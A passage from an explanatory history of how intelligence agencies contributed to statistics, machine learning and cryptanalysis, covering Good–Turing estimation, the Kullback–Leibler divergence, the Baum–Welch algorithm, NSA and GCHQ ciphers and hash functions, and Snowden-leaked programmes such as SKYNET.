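| 2 | saw, and | 2/20 = 10% | 3/20 × 1/2 = 7.5% |

The estimated total probability of all unseen words is n₁/N, or 8/20. If one of the 20 words in the sample is removed at random, the chance that it doesn't occur among the other 19 is 8/20, because eight words appeared only once. This suggests that the next word drawn will be new about 40% of the time.

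The formula fails for *dog*, because no word appears four times and the estimate comes out as zero. In practice, statisticians first smooth the counts into a curve. Good worked out how to do this and, with Turing's permission, published the method in *Biometrika* in 1953, after the formula had been secret for about twelve years. The journal normally printed an author's employer, but Zabell points out that it omitted Good's, which was GCHQ. Good revealed the connection with Enigma only in 2000, after it had been secret for almost sixty years.

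Language models had the same problem on a larger scale. Before neural networks took over, a typical model predicted the next word by counting how often each word had followed the previous two. Most possible three-word sequences never occur even in a large collection of text, and a model that gave them zero probability would treat ordinary sentences as impossible. Good–Turing estimation became a standard way to reserve some probability for unseen sequences, especially in speech recognition. Today's models hardly need it, because they predict tokens rather than whole words and their networks give every token at least a small probability.

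At Bletchley Park, a simpler observation replaced the formula. Operators crossed out each group they had used, so the popular ones ran out. On a night shift, Good noticed that operators also weren't choosing the two extra letters at random, as they were supposed to. About twenty messages were then enough to identify the table.

### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

Before using a test, a code-breaker wants to know how much evidence it is likely to provide. Suppose P and Q are two hypotheses that give outcome i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ. If P is true, the average weight of evidence for it from one observation is

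D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ.

In the Enigma test, P gives a match the probability 1/17 and Q gives it 1/26. The divergence is

1/17 × 1.85 − 16/17 × 0.093 ≈ 0.021 decibans per letter

so a code-breaker would need some 800 letters to collect the 17 decibans that merely bring the right alignment to even odds. That is four times the longest message. Turing calculated averages of this kind to evaluate his Enigma method in advance, according to Good.

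Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, both American government cryptanalysts, published the general theory in 1951. *On information and sufficiency* presented it as an extension of Claude Shannon's mathematical definition of information. Kullback had joined the US Army's code-breaking service in 1930, as it was being formed, and wrote the textbook *Statistical Methods in Cryptanalysis*. When the 1951 paper appeared, he was working for the Armed Forces Security Agency, which the NSA replaced the following year, as the NSA historian Brenda McIntire recounts in *The Secret Career of Solomon Kullback*. He later ran the NSA's research and development.

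The origin of the idea is less clear. The army sent Kullback to Britain in May 1942, according to the agency's biography, *Dr. Solomon Kullback*, and he spent three months at Bletchley Park, where he saw the work on Enigma (*The legacy of Bletchley Park on UK mathematics*, 2024). Good, who had used the sum of D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) in secret work during the war, later called Kullback an "intensive user" of the same quantities. But Jeffreys published a use of that sum in 1946, so statisticians could read about it soon after the war, whoever had the idea first. Good suspected that Jeffreys had heard about it from Turing, which is possible, though Good had an obvious interest in who got the credit.

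The divergence is widely used in machine learning. When a language model is trained to predict the next token, the usual measure of its error is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Averaged over a large body of text, this error is the sum of the text's own unpredictability, which no training can remove, and the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Reducing the error therefore means reducing the divergence. When developers refine a model with people's ratings, they often use the divergence to penalise it for moving too far from its earlier version, because otherwise it may drift into strange text that happens to score well.

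### Hidden Markov models

A Markov chain moves from state to state, and the probability of each move depends only on the present state. In a hidden Markov model, an observer cannot see the states, only outputs whose probabilities depend on them. For example, the states could be the sequence of speech sounds a speaker makes, and the output could be the recording a computer receives.

In 1963 Lloyd Welch, a mathematician at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, found a way to learn such a model from the outputs alone. Suppose two radio operators, A and B, share a shift, and an eavesdropper can tell only whether each message comes fast or slow. She begins with guesses. Either operator is equally likely to send the first message, and the other takes over for the next one with probability 1/4. A sends fast three-quarters of the time, and B a quarter of the time. She then hears a fast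 message followed by a slow one. There are four possible histories:

| Senders | Probability under her guesses | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/128 | 9/28 |
| A, then B | 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 9/128 | 9/28 |
| B, then A | 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/128 | 1/28 |
| B, then B | 1/2 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/128 | 9/28 |

Working out these shares is the expectation step. In the maximisation step, she replaces each guess with the frequency that the shares imply. A sent the first message in 18/28 of the total and handed over to B in 9/28, so her new estimate of the probability that A hands over is 9/18, or 1/2. For B it is 1/10. After she updates the other guesses the same way, the probability of hearing fast and then slow rises from 22% to 28%. She repeats both steps until the probability stops rising.

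Two messages are far too few to learn anything reliable, but the table becomes unmanageable with more. With two operators, a thousand messages have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories. The algorithm avoids listing them by sweeping through the messages once forwards and once backwards. At each message, the forward sweep calculates, for each possible sender, the probability of everything heard so far, and the backward sweep does the same for everything heard afterwards. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the shares. Each sweep takes about 4,000 steps.

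The Russian engineer Ruslan Stratonovich had already published both sweeps, but he assumed that the model's probabilities were known. Welch, who had not seen Stratonovich's paper, added the part that learns the probabilities. Jack Ferguson, who joined the Princeton centre in 1962, gives this history in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023).

Welch could give only a plausible argument that each round would improve the model. His colleague Leonard Baum wanted a proof and spent about two years on the question. He had a programmer try the procedure on many invented polynomials, and the score went up every time. He put the problem to visiting mathematicians for a summer or two before Jack Eagon found a proof. The proof shows that no round makes the model worse, but the procedure may settle on a model that is not the best possible.

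### From Princeton to speech recognition

Baum and Petrie published the theory in an open journal in 1966, three years after Welch's discovery, as *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains*. Baum and Eagon published the proof a year later. Little in the titles suggests a use in speech, and for some time few speech researchers noticed the papers.

Jim Baker, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, read Baum's papers and applied their methods to speech in the early 1970s. Accounts differ on how IBM came to the method. Rabiner recalled in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model* that Baker introduced it when he and his wife Janet joined the company. But *An Introduction to the Application of the Theory of Probabilistic Functions* (1983), which Rabiner wrote with two Bell Labs colleagues, credited IBM with proposing it independently of Baker. In both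 accounts, the theory came from Baum's published work.

The method spread widely only after 1980, when the Princeton centre got special permission to invite outside researchers to lectures by Ferguson and his colleagues. Three people came from Bell Labs, and two of them then gave their own lectures there, which drew in Rabiner. The Bell Labs group improved the method so that it could handle continuous measurements instead of having to sort sounds into a fixed set of categories. Rabiner published a tutorial in 1989, and by the early 1990s hidden Markov models were the preferred technology for speech recognition. He estimated that hundreds of millions of people eventually used such systems over the telephone. Neural networks have since largely replaced hidden Markov models.

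Secrecy accounts for at most three of the roughly thirty years between Welch's discovery and its general use. In the remaining years, people had to notice the papers, learn the method and adapt it, and computers had to become fast enough. The centre's openness in 1980 probably helped speech recognition more than its head start in 1963 did.

### What the agencies kept back

Government censors had to clear every paper from the Princeton centre, and Ferguson thought it fortunate that Baum's got through. He did not say what problem Welch had been trying to solve. He added that Welch and Baum never wrote an unclassified paper together, and "I say no more about OTHER joint papers!" The IEEE Information Theory Society lists cryptanalysis among the algorithm's uses, so code-breaking is a reasonable guess, but there is no public account of what the algorithm was used to break.

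Ferguson recalled that his colleagues had extended the algorithm well beyond Markov models, often without publishing. In 1977 three academics, Dempster, Laird and Rubin, published a general method of the same kind, the EM algorithm, named after its expectation and maximisation steps. It became a basic tool of statistics. Baum felt that they had slighted his group's work. His group may well have had much of the general method first, but by Ferguson's account the academics' version was probably more general, and everyone else learned that version.

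Classification is also a poor guide to whether an idea is still secret. In 1965 Good wrote an article on Turing's likelihood ratios for the NSA's internal journal. It was marked unclassified, but the agency released it only in 2011, after an appeal under the Freedom of Information Act. Zabell noted that its technical results had apparently been public for more than three decades by then.

The agencies and their contractors were therefore an early source of ideas for machine learning, and they may have had others that never became public. But the field advanced most through ideas that outsiders could read, correct and build on.

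## Public tests of agency algorithms and captured code

Outsiders can sometimes examine an intelligence agency's work even when the agency hasn't explained it. The NSA publishes algorithms for other people to use, and university researchers can obtain spyware left on a victim's computer. As with the Data Encryption Standard, outsiders can then look for signs of knowledge that nobody had published. Five cases since 1990 allow this kind of examination.

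### SHA-0 and its one-bit correction

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. People usually sign the digest rather than the whole message because it is quicker. This is safe only if nobody can find a collision, which is two different messages with the same digest. If a contract for £1,000 and another for £1,000,000 have the same digest, a signature on the first is also valid for the second.

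Collisions must exist, because there are more messages than digests. For a digest of n bits, finding two messages with the same digest takes about 2^(n/2) random tries. (For the same reason, a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday.) With 160 bits that means 2⁸⁰ messages, and cryptographers consider a hash function broken, at least on paper, if someone finds a faster way to produce a collision.

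In May 1993 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a 160-bit hash function written by the NSA, now known as SHA-0. Less than a year later, NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" in it. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) gave the correction but not the reason for it. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995), which brought the corrected version, SHA-1, into force that October, also left out the reason.

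The correction added one small step. SHA-0 takes 16 words of 32 bits each from the message and expands them to 80. It makes each new word by combining four earlier ones with XOR, which writes a 1 wherever an odd number of the inputs have a 1. With four-bit words, for example, 0011, 0101, 0000 and 0001 give 0111. SHA-1 does the same, then rotates each new word one place to the left, so 0111 becomes 1110.

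In 1998 Chabaud and Joux, two cryptographers at a French military electronics centre, showed in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* why the rotation matters. Without it, the first bit of each new word depends only on the first bits of earlier words, the second only on the second bits, and so on. The stretching therefore splits into 32 identical small problems with 16 input bits each, and a computer can try all 65,536 inputs. They searched for a pattern of changes to the message whose effects would cancel out by the end, and found 128 inputs that met their basic conditions. The best pattern led to a theoretical attack of 2⁶¹ steps, about 500,000 times faster than a random search.

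The rotation mixes the bit positions, so an attacker can no longer study them separately. SHA-0 has patterns with only 27 changes, while SHA-1 almost certainly has no suitable pattern with fewer than 100. Each change makes the attack at least four times harder, so an attack with 100 changes would take at least 2²⁰⁰ steps, which is infeasible. Chabaud and Joux concluded that the new stretching step "seems to be designed to counter this kind of attack".

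The NSA therefore very probably knew of a similar attack by April 1994. The Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang found one independently in 1997, so the lead was three to four years. Outsiders did not produce two messages with the same SHA-0 hash until 2004. Biham, Chen and colleagues put the work at 2⁵¹ steps in *Collisions of SHA-0 and reduced SHA-1*.

The NSA had nevertheless released a flawed function. Schneier (1994), in *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA*, suggested that the agency had skipped its usual long review and adapted MD4 to avoid exposing an algorithm of its own. MD4 was a hash function that Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, had published about two years earlier. If Schneier was right, the NSA may have already known of the attack in 1993 and failed to try it. It may equally have discovered the attack only after publication, when its researchers continued testing the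 function.

SHA-1 was eventually broken too. In 2004 NIST said that the latest results did not call its security into question, but early the next year Wang and two colleagues announced an attack faster than a random search. Outsiders do not know whether the NSA had expected this. The agency had already designed the SHA-2 family, which produces longer digests and which nobody has publicly broken, but that does not show foresight, because the government needed longer digests anyway to match its new, longer encryption keys.

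### Skipjack's margin of one round

The NSA designed the Skipjack cipher for the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but would have let the government recover the keys. Skipjack belonged to a family of ciphers meant for secrets at every level of classification, so it represents the agency's serious work better than SHA-0 does. According to Schneier, the NSA claimed to have spent five years designing and analysing it, building on seven earlier years of design. He also predicted that the agency would never release it, because the publication of DES had taught a generation of outsiders how to analyse ciphers.

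The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) dates its first notes to the following day. A week later, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) reported an attack that breaks a version of Skipjack with just 3 of its 320 XOR operations removed. A personal computer could run the attack in seconds.

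The real cipher, Skipjack, was much harder to break. It encrypts 64 bits at a time with an 80-bit key, in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes the best attack, first presented in 1999, which works on the cipher if either the first or the last round is removed.

This attack uses a difference between messages that can never occur, whereas ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences that occur unusually often. Skipjack divides each block into four words. If two messages differ only in the second word as they enter round 5, their fourth words will be identical after round 16. But if the same two messages differ only in the first word after round 28, working backwards shows that their fourth words must have been different after round 16. These results contradict each other, so no key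 can lead from the first difference to the second. An attacker who tries a key and finds both differences knows that the key is wrong. Code-breakers at Bletchley Park used a similar shortcut against Enigma, which never encrypted a letter as itself.

Discarding wrong keys in this way breaks 31 rounds in about 2⁷⁸ steps, four times faster than trying every key. The attack also needs 2⁶⁴ bits of memory, about two million terabytes, so it was never a practical threat. Against all 32 rounds, it is slower than trying every key because each pair of messages eliminates too few keys for the work involved.

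A margin of one round could mean that the NSA knew this attack and used exactly as many rounds as it needed. Some details of the design support that reading. If the NSA had alternated its two types of round every five rounds instead of every eight, the impossible difference would have spanned 27 rounds instead of 24, and the attack would presumably have covered more rounds. The version without the three XORs is easy to break, which also suggests that the designers placed them carefully.

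But a designer who knew that an attack reached 31 rounds would probably have wanted a margin of more than one round. Four extra rounds would have made the cipher only about an eighth slower, and attacks tend to improve. *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, an encyclopaedia article, reports that Schneier took the result as a sign that the NSA had not known the technique. The designers may have defended well against older attacks and been lucky with this one. If the attack's reach were equally likely to be any number of rounds from 21 to 40, it would be exactly 31 one time in twenty.

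Such luck is too common to rule out, so Skipjack is good evidence that the NSA designed ciphers skillfully but poor evidence that it knew of a secret attack. If the NSA knew of impossible differentials when it finished the cipher, it was at least five years ahead of outside researchers. If it did not, outside researchers had a new technique that the agency lacked, and they applied it to Skipjack within a year of seeing the cipher.

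### Flame's forged certificate

In May 2012, security researchers found Flame, spyware that recorded keystrokes, conversations and documents on computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. Unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that the United States and Israel had developed it together. Neither government has confirmed this, so Flame is only a probable example of an agency's work.

Flame spread by posing as a Windows update, with a signature that Windows accepted as Microsoft's. Its makers had got Microsoft to sign a harmless certificate (a signed file that vouches for its holder). Its digest matched that of a second certificate, so the signature was valid for both, and the second certificate let them sign software. The digests came from MD5, an old hash function that Microsoft had largely abandoned but overlooked in one licensing service.

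Outsiders already knew how to forge a certificate this way. Wang and her colleagues published the first MD5 collisions in 2004. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two co-authors published a stronger method that lets an attacker choose a different beginning for each of the two messages, which a forger needs to do. Another team that included Stevens then used the method to forge a certificate, and a public software toolkit followed in 2009. When Flame appeared, most people assumed that its makers had used the toolkit.

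The harmless certificate is lost, but collision attacks leave unusual patterns in the data, and in *Counter-cryptanalysis* Stevens used them to reconstruct its colliding part from the forged certificate. The patterns showed that the forgers had used a method nobody had published. The forged certificate was valid from 19 February 2010, and Stevens guessed that work on the method began after the 2007 paper but before the toolkit came out. His employer, the Dutch research institute CWI, quoted him in 2012 as saying that the design had "required world-class cryptanalysis".

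Fillinger and Stevens studied the attack more closely three years later and rated it less highly. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, they estimated that one collision took about 2⁴⁹·³ MD5 calculations, against 2⁴⁴·⁵⁵ for the public method of 2009. Flame's method therefore took about 27 times as much computation, and would have taken about four times as much even with the best possible settings. It needed some 40,000 hours on a single processor core, or three days on 560 cores, which was within reach of a university group. They found clear expertise but "no indications at all of superior techniques".

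The later assessment deserves more weight because it used a fuller reconstruction that corrected errors in the first. Flame's makers may have had a better method and not used it, either to keep it secret or because the one they used was good enough. They had little reason to keep one secret, because in 2010 nobody had publicly shown that a collision could reveal the method behind it, and using the public toolkit would have hidden their knowledge better than using a method of their own. Flame therefore shows only the minimum its makers could do, which was roughly what outsiders could do at the time.

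The method also suggests a limit on its developers' computing power. A reviewer of the 2015 paper noted that a plain search without mathematical shortcuts would have taken about 2⁶⁴·⁸⁵ steps. That is some 48,000 times the estimated computation their method required, and if they could have run such a search, they would not have needed to invent the method.

### Dual_EC_DRBG's possible hidden key

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages. In 2006 NIST approved four random-number generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It depends on two fixed public values, P and Q, and the NSA did not explain how it chose them.

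In a simplified version with ordinary numbers, P = 10, Q = 5, and only remainders after dividing by 23 are kept. If the generator's secret number is 7, it outputs Q⁷, which leaves 17, and replaces the secret number with P⁷, which leaves 14. Most people can't use the 17 to predict the next output, but whoever chose P may know that it was made as Q³, since 125 leaves 10. That person can cube the output to turn Q⁷ into P⁷. Since 17³ leaves 14, they learn the new secret number and can predict that the next output will be 5¹⁴, which leaves 13.

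The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve instead of these small numbers, and it discards 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper would have to test about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do easily. The attack does not work for someone who does not know how P and Q are related.

Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, described such a hidden key in a patent application in 2005, before NIST approved the generator. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft warned about it publicly in 2007. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA holds the key, but no outsider has proved that it does.

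If it does, the agency's advantage came from its position in the standards process, which let it choose numbers that other people would build into their products. Others could use the same method. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced the value of Q.

### Soliloquy and structured lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points that extends forever, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A two-dimensional example is the set of points (x, y) for which x + 4y is divisible by 17. It contains (1, 4) and (−4, 1), and every other point in it is a sum of whole-number multiples of these two. Because these two points are short, they make it easy to find the lattice point nearest to any given place. Short points are easy to find in two dimensions, but nobody knows a practical way to find them in hundreds of dimensions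 for a well-chosen lattice, so they make good secret keys.

This lattice is also structured because it has extra symmetry. Rotating (1, 4) by a right angle gives (−4, 1), so one point determines the other. In a thousand dimensions, describing an ordinary lattice can take a million numbers, while a structured one may need only a thousand. Designers like structured lattices because the keys are small and the calculations are fast, but an attacker may also be able to exploit the symmetry.

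Soliloquy was a public-key scheme of this kind, designed at CESG, GCHQ's information-security arm. In a toy version using the lattice above, the public key is the pair 17 and 4, and the secret key is the point (1, 4). To send the small pair (1, −1), the sender calculates 1 + 4 × (−1) = −3 and sends the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 14. The recipient uses the short points to quickly find the lattice point nearest to (14, 0), which is (13, 1). Subtracting it from (14, 0) gives the original pair, (1, −1).

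Peter Campbell, Michael Groves and Dan Shepherd of CESG described the scheme's history in *Soliloquy: A Cautionary Tale* (2014). Shepherd proposed it in 2007, and CESG dropped it after finding, between 2010 and 2013, that a large quantum computer could break it. In many dimensions, infinitely many vectors can generate the same lattice as the secret one, but nearly all of them are very long. The quantum computer would find one of these, and an ordinary computer could then use the lattice's symmetry to shorten it to the secret key.

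Academics were working on similar schemes and on ways to attack them. Three American mathematicians had introduced a structured-lattice scheme, NTRU, in 1996, so GCHQ was working in a field that outsiders had opened. In 2009, about two years after CESG devised Soliloquy, Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren posted a scheme very close to it. In February 2014, eight months before the CESG paper, Daniel Bernstein publicly proposed a related line of attack on lattices with this symmetry. That spring another group presented a quantum algorithm for part of the problem. The CESG paper only sketched its attack, and academics filled in and proved the main steps over the next two years.

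GCHQ's lead on the scheme was therefore about two years. Its lead on the attack is harder to measure because the agency published before anyone else had put the whole argument together, but the public work from 2014 suggests it was at most a few years. No one has shown that the attack works against the structured-lattice encryption that NIST standardised in 2024, which uses a different kind of secret.

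### Whether the lead shrank after 1990

| Case | What the agency knew | When outsiders knew it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-0 | a collision attack, by April 1994 | 1997–98 | 3 to 4 years |
| Skipjack | perhaps impossible differentials, by 1993 | 1998 | none, or at least 5 years |
| Flame | its own collision method, by early 2010 | a cheaper method, by 2009 | none visible |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | how to hide a key in it, by 2006 | 2005 | none |
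| Soliloquy, the scheme | 2007 | 2009 | about 2 years |
| Soliloquy, the attack | 2010–13 | 2014–16, partly from GCHQ's own paper | a few years at most |

None of these leads is known to come close to the 16 years for which IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret. There is also good reason to expect shorter leads, since the attack on SHA-0 grew out of differential cryptanalysis and outsiders needed only a few years to adapt that method once it was public. More outsiders were also able to do this work, partly thanks to DES, whose release Schneier considered the NSA's biggest cryptographic mistake. By the 2000s, universities in China, Israel and Europe were producing the leading work on hash functions.

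The figures are weaker evidence of a decline than they appear. The median of the five pre-1990 leads is 3 years and 5 months, which is close to SHA-0's. Most of the apparent decline comes from a single 16-year lead, which ran from 1974 to 1990. Recent leads also look shorter partly because long ones have not had time to end. A 16-year lead that began in 2015 would stay hidden until 2031.

Five cases are very few, and agencies have reason not to publish any algorithm that would reveal their best ideas. As with the declassified papers, nobody can count the discoveries that outsiders have yet to make. The cases suggest that a lead of a few years on a narrow problem is normal and that a much longer lead is harder to keep than it was in the 1970s, but they cannot rule out a longer lead.

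## What leaked documents showed

In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's internal documents. The agency did not choose which ones to release, as it does with declassified papers and published algorithms, and the people who wrote them expected only readers with clearances. The documents are therefore the closest outsiders have come to an unannounced inspection. But managers seeking funding had reason to describe their projects as promising, so the documents are more likely to overstate the agency's progress than to understate it.

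### The quantum computing programme

In January 2014 the Washington Post reported that the NSA was trying to build a quantum computer large enough to break RSA encryption and the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. An agency that secretly had one could read much of the world's encrypted traffic. Resnick and Koren (2014), in *Snowden's Latest Leak*, thought this might be the leak closest to science fiction, though they noted that the NSA had acknowledged research on quantum computing in 2009.

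The plans were modest. The Washington Post's *CBJB Quantum Excerpts* (2014) come from the code-breaking part of the secret budget for 2013 and describe a project called Penetrating Hard Targets, which paid for basic research "to determine if, and how, a cryptologically useful quantum computer can be built". The goal for the year was complete control of two semiconductor qubits. The researchers were also to demonstrate dynamical decoupling, in which carefully timed pulses cancel some of the disturbance that ruins a qubit's state.

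Breaking commonly used encryption would take thousands of nearly error-free qubits, each probably built from many ordinary ones. By 2011 physicists in Innsbruck had already entangled 14 qubits made from charged atoms. Semiconductor qubits are a different technology, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but two qubits are too few to break a useful code. The research was part of a programme costing $79.7 million, according to DW's *NSA building super computer* (2014), and the quantum work presumably cost less than that. The Post found that the NSA was no further ahead than civilian laboratories, according to SlashGear's *NSA Project Working Towards Encryption-Breaking Quantum Computer, Reveals Snowden Doc*.

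The funding request is better evidence that the agency had no working quantum computer than a failed search for one would be. A planner whose agency already had such a machine would hardly request money to learn whether one could be built. He might if the machine belonged to a classified program he had no access to, but then the agency would be paying twice for the same research and keeping the answer from its own physicists.

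### Transcribing telephone calls

The NSA records far more speech than its staff can listen to. Thomas Drake, a former NSA linguist who left in 2008, remembered a big push after the September 11 attacks to make the recordings more useful. "There weren't enough ears," he told Dan Froomkin for a 2015 Intercept article, which ZNetwork republished as *The Computers Are Listening*.

Froomkin found that NSA analysts were discussing "Google for Voice" in 2006, according to Common Dreams (2015). This software produced rough transcripts of calls and phonetic representations, which record sounds rather than words. Analysts can search the sounds for names missing from the software's dictionary.

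Software can make many errors and still be useful for finding calls that contain a keyword. Suppose it misses half of all mentions, and a target uses the word once in each of five calls. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding at least one of the calls is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Customers would not accept dictation software that missed half the words. The NSA could therefore get a lot out of technology no better than a company's, so the value it placed on its system is poor evidence that the system was superior.

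Longreads' *Technology, Privacy, and Searchable Text* (2015) quotes Froomkin's comparison of NSA and commercial systems. Deep neural networks had made transcripts much cleaner, and he wrote that the NSA had secretly been making the same kinds of advances seen in commercial products. The agency had been releasing improved systems internally for more than a decade. He attributed its progress to its computing power and archive of recordings.

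The NSA may well have led in speech recognition for particular languages. Truthout reported that the documents suggested frequent use of the technology in Iraq, Afghanistan and Mexico. In 2006 companies had little commercial reason to build a recogniser for noisy Iraqi telephone calls, but the NSA had a reason to build one and the recordings to do it with. It probably used the same method as companies did, since nearly every speech recogniser then presumably still relied on hidden Markov models.

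### SKYNET's search for couriers

The Intercept (2015) also revealed SKYNET, an NSA programme that searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like Al Qaeda's couriers. Couriers mattered because they could lead to the people they served, as when the CIA found Osama bin Laden by tracking one.

The programme used metadata, which records who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The NSA obtained these records in bulk from Pakistan's main telephone companies. In The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012, NSA analysts describe an experiment in which they calculated 80 features for each of about 55 million phones. A companion presentation published the same day lists behaviour that interested them, such as regular trips between certain cities, overnight stays, airport visits, frequent changes of handset or SIM card, and receiving calls without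 making any.

The analysts had only seven known couriers to learn from. They first averaged the couriers' features and scored every phone by how close it was to that average. A cutoff that caught half of the couriers also flagged 20% of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million across the full set.

They did much better with a random forest, a method that the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman had published in 2001. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts phones by a series of questions, such as whether a phone had used more than 40 masts in a month and, if so, whether nearly all its calls were incoming. Software picks the questions that best separate the couriers from everyone else in the training examples. A single tree easily picks up coincidences in those examples, such as three of the couriers having travelled on a Tuesday. To avoid this, the software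 builds hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample of the examples, and bases each question on one of a few randomly chosen features. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. Coincidences differ from tree to tree, so the other trees tend to outweigh them.

The analysts tested the forest by training it on six of the seven couriers and a sample of ordinary phones, then checking how highly it scored the seventh courier. They repeated this with each courier left out in turn. The ordinary phones came from 100,000 chosen at random, which the analysts assumed did not belong to couriers. At the cutoff that caught half of the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the ordinary phones. The analysts then added phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns from NSA reports that contained the word "courier" to the training data, and the false-positive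 rate fell to 0.008%.

That lower rate is eight phones out of 100,000. The figure for couriers is even less reliable. If the seven were typical, a cutoff that catches half of them could still catch anywhere from about 18% to 82% of other couriers. The extra examples also made the mean reciprocal rank slightly worse. On this measure, a courier scores 1 for being ranked first and 1/10 for being ranked tenth, and the average fell from about 1/10 to 1/14. The additions apparently removed many false alarms but pushed the best-ranked couriers down a little.

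### Error rates across 55 million phones

Both error rates look tiny, but the forest had to search an enormous number of phones for very few couriers. The table uses two invented figures for the number of couriers in Pakistan, 100 and 1,000. In both cases, the forest catches half.

| | False-alarm rate 0.18% | False-alarm rate 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phones flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Share of flagged phones that are couriers', if there are 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 89 |
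| Share of flagged phones that are couriers', if there are 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |

Turing's units make the problem easy to see. At the lower rate, a flag is worth 10 × log₁₀(0.5/0.00008), or 38.0 decibans, which is very strong evidence. But if there are 100 couriers, the odds on any one phone start at 1 to 550,000, or −57.4 decibans. The total is

−57.4 + 38.0 = −19.4 decibans

or odds of about 1 to 88. Any search for something rare has this difficulty. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) gives the example of European airline screening, where a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag about 500,000 passengers a year.

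Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, warned that SKYNET might have wrongly labelled up to 99,000 Pakistanis as terrorists. They observed that a false-alarm rate of 0.008%, though excellent for a spam filter, is terrible when a mistake can kill someone. The arithmetic is right, but 99,000 comes from the weaker version of the classifier, and the figure holds only if the NSA acted on every phone above the cutoff.

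The slides suggest that the analysts worked from the top of the list instead. Among the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, whereas a random draw would have included fewer than one on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". This is weak evidence because the NSA had probably singled out some of those 21 for the same travel habits that the forest was trained to detect. If the extra training numbers were still in the list, the forest had also been trained on some of the phones it was scoring. The other 479 could have been undiscovered couriers or people with similar travel habits, such as lorry drivers.

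In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that testing it on its own training records would be worthless. The analysts avoided the most obvious form of that mistake by leaving each courier out of the training data before testing the model on that courier. But if some of the seven worked together and travelled the same roads, training on six would have made the seventh much easier for the random forest to identify.

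The classifier might also mistake a reporter who meets militants for a courier, because its 80 features of phone use did not include the reason for a trip. In the analysts' own showcase example, the highest-scoring phone that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the slide labels a member of Al Qaeda. Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden and denied belonging to the group. He was already on an American terrorism watch list, so the classifier had found someone whom the government suspected, perhaps wrongly, before the analysis.

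### Whether the output was a lead or a target

Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Critics connected his remark with SKYNET, but the documents do not show that the programme chose anyone for a drone strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argued that analysts and commanders more likely weighed SKYNET's results as one of several sources. The companion presentation supports this, since it calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and decide which deserve attention.

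Zaidan later sued, claiming that SKYNET had put him on the government's list of people to kill. In 2018 a federal court dismissed his claim because he had offered only speculation to connect SKYNET's list to the kill list. The court allowed a fellow plaintiff, an American who said he had narrowly escaped five attacks in Syria, to continue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) describes the case.

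The reply is fairly convincing about how the NSA used the list, but it does not remove the danger. Just Security also worried that commanders might rely on metadata where they lacked informants. A list in which one name in 89 is right would be a dreadful way to choose whom to kill, even though it could save analysts a great deal of work in choosing whom to investigate next.

### Ways around encryption

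The most suggestive claim in the leak is about code-breaking. In the summary of the 2013 intelligence budget, which the Washington Post published that August, then Director of National Intelligence James Clapper wrote that the agencies were investing in "groundbreaking" cryptanalysis. He could have meant new mathematics of the kind that Cocks found at GCHQ, or a very large computer. He was also asking Congress for money, so he may have had reason to overstate the work.

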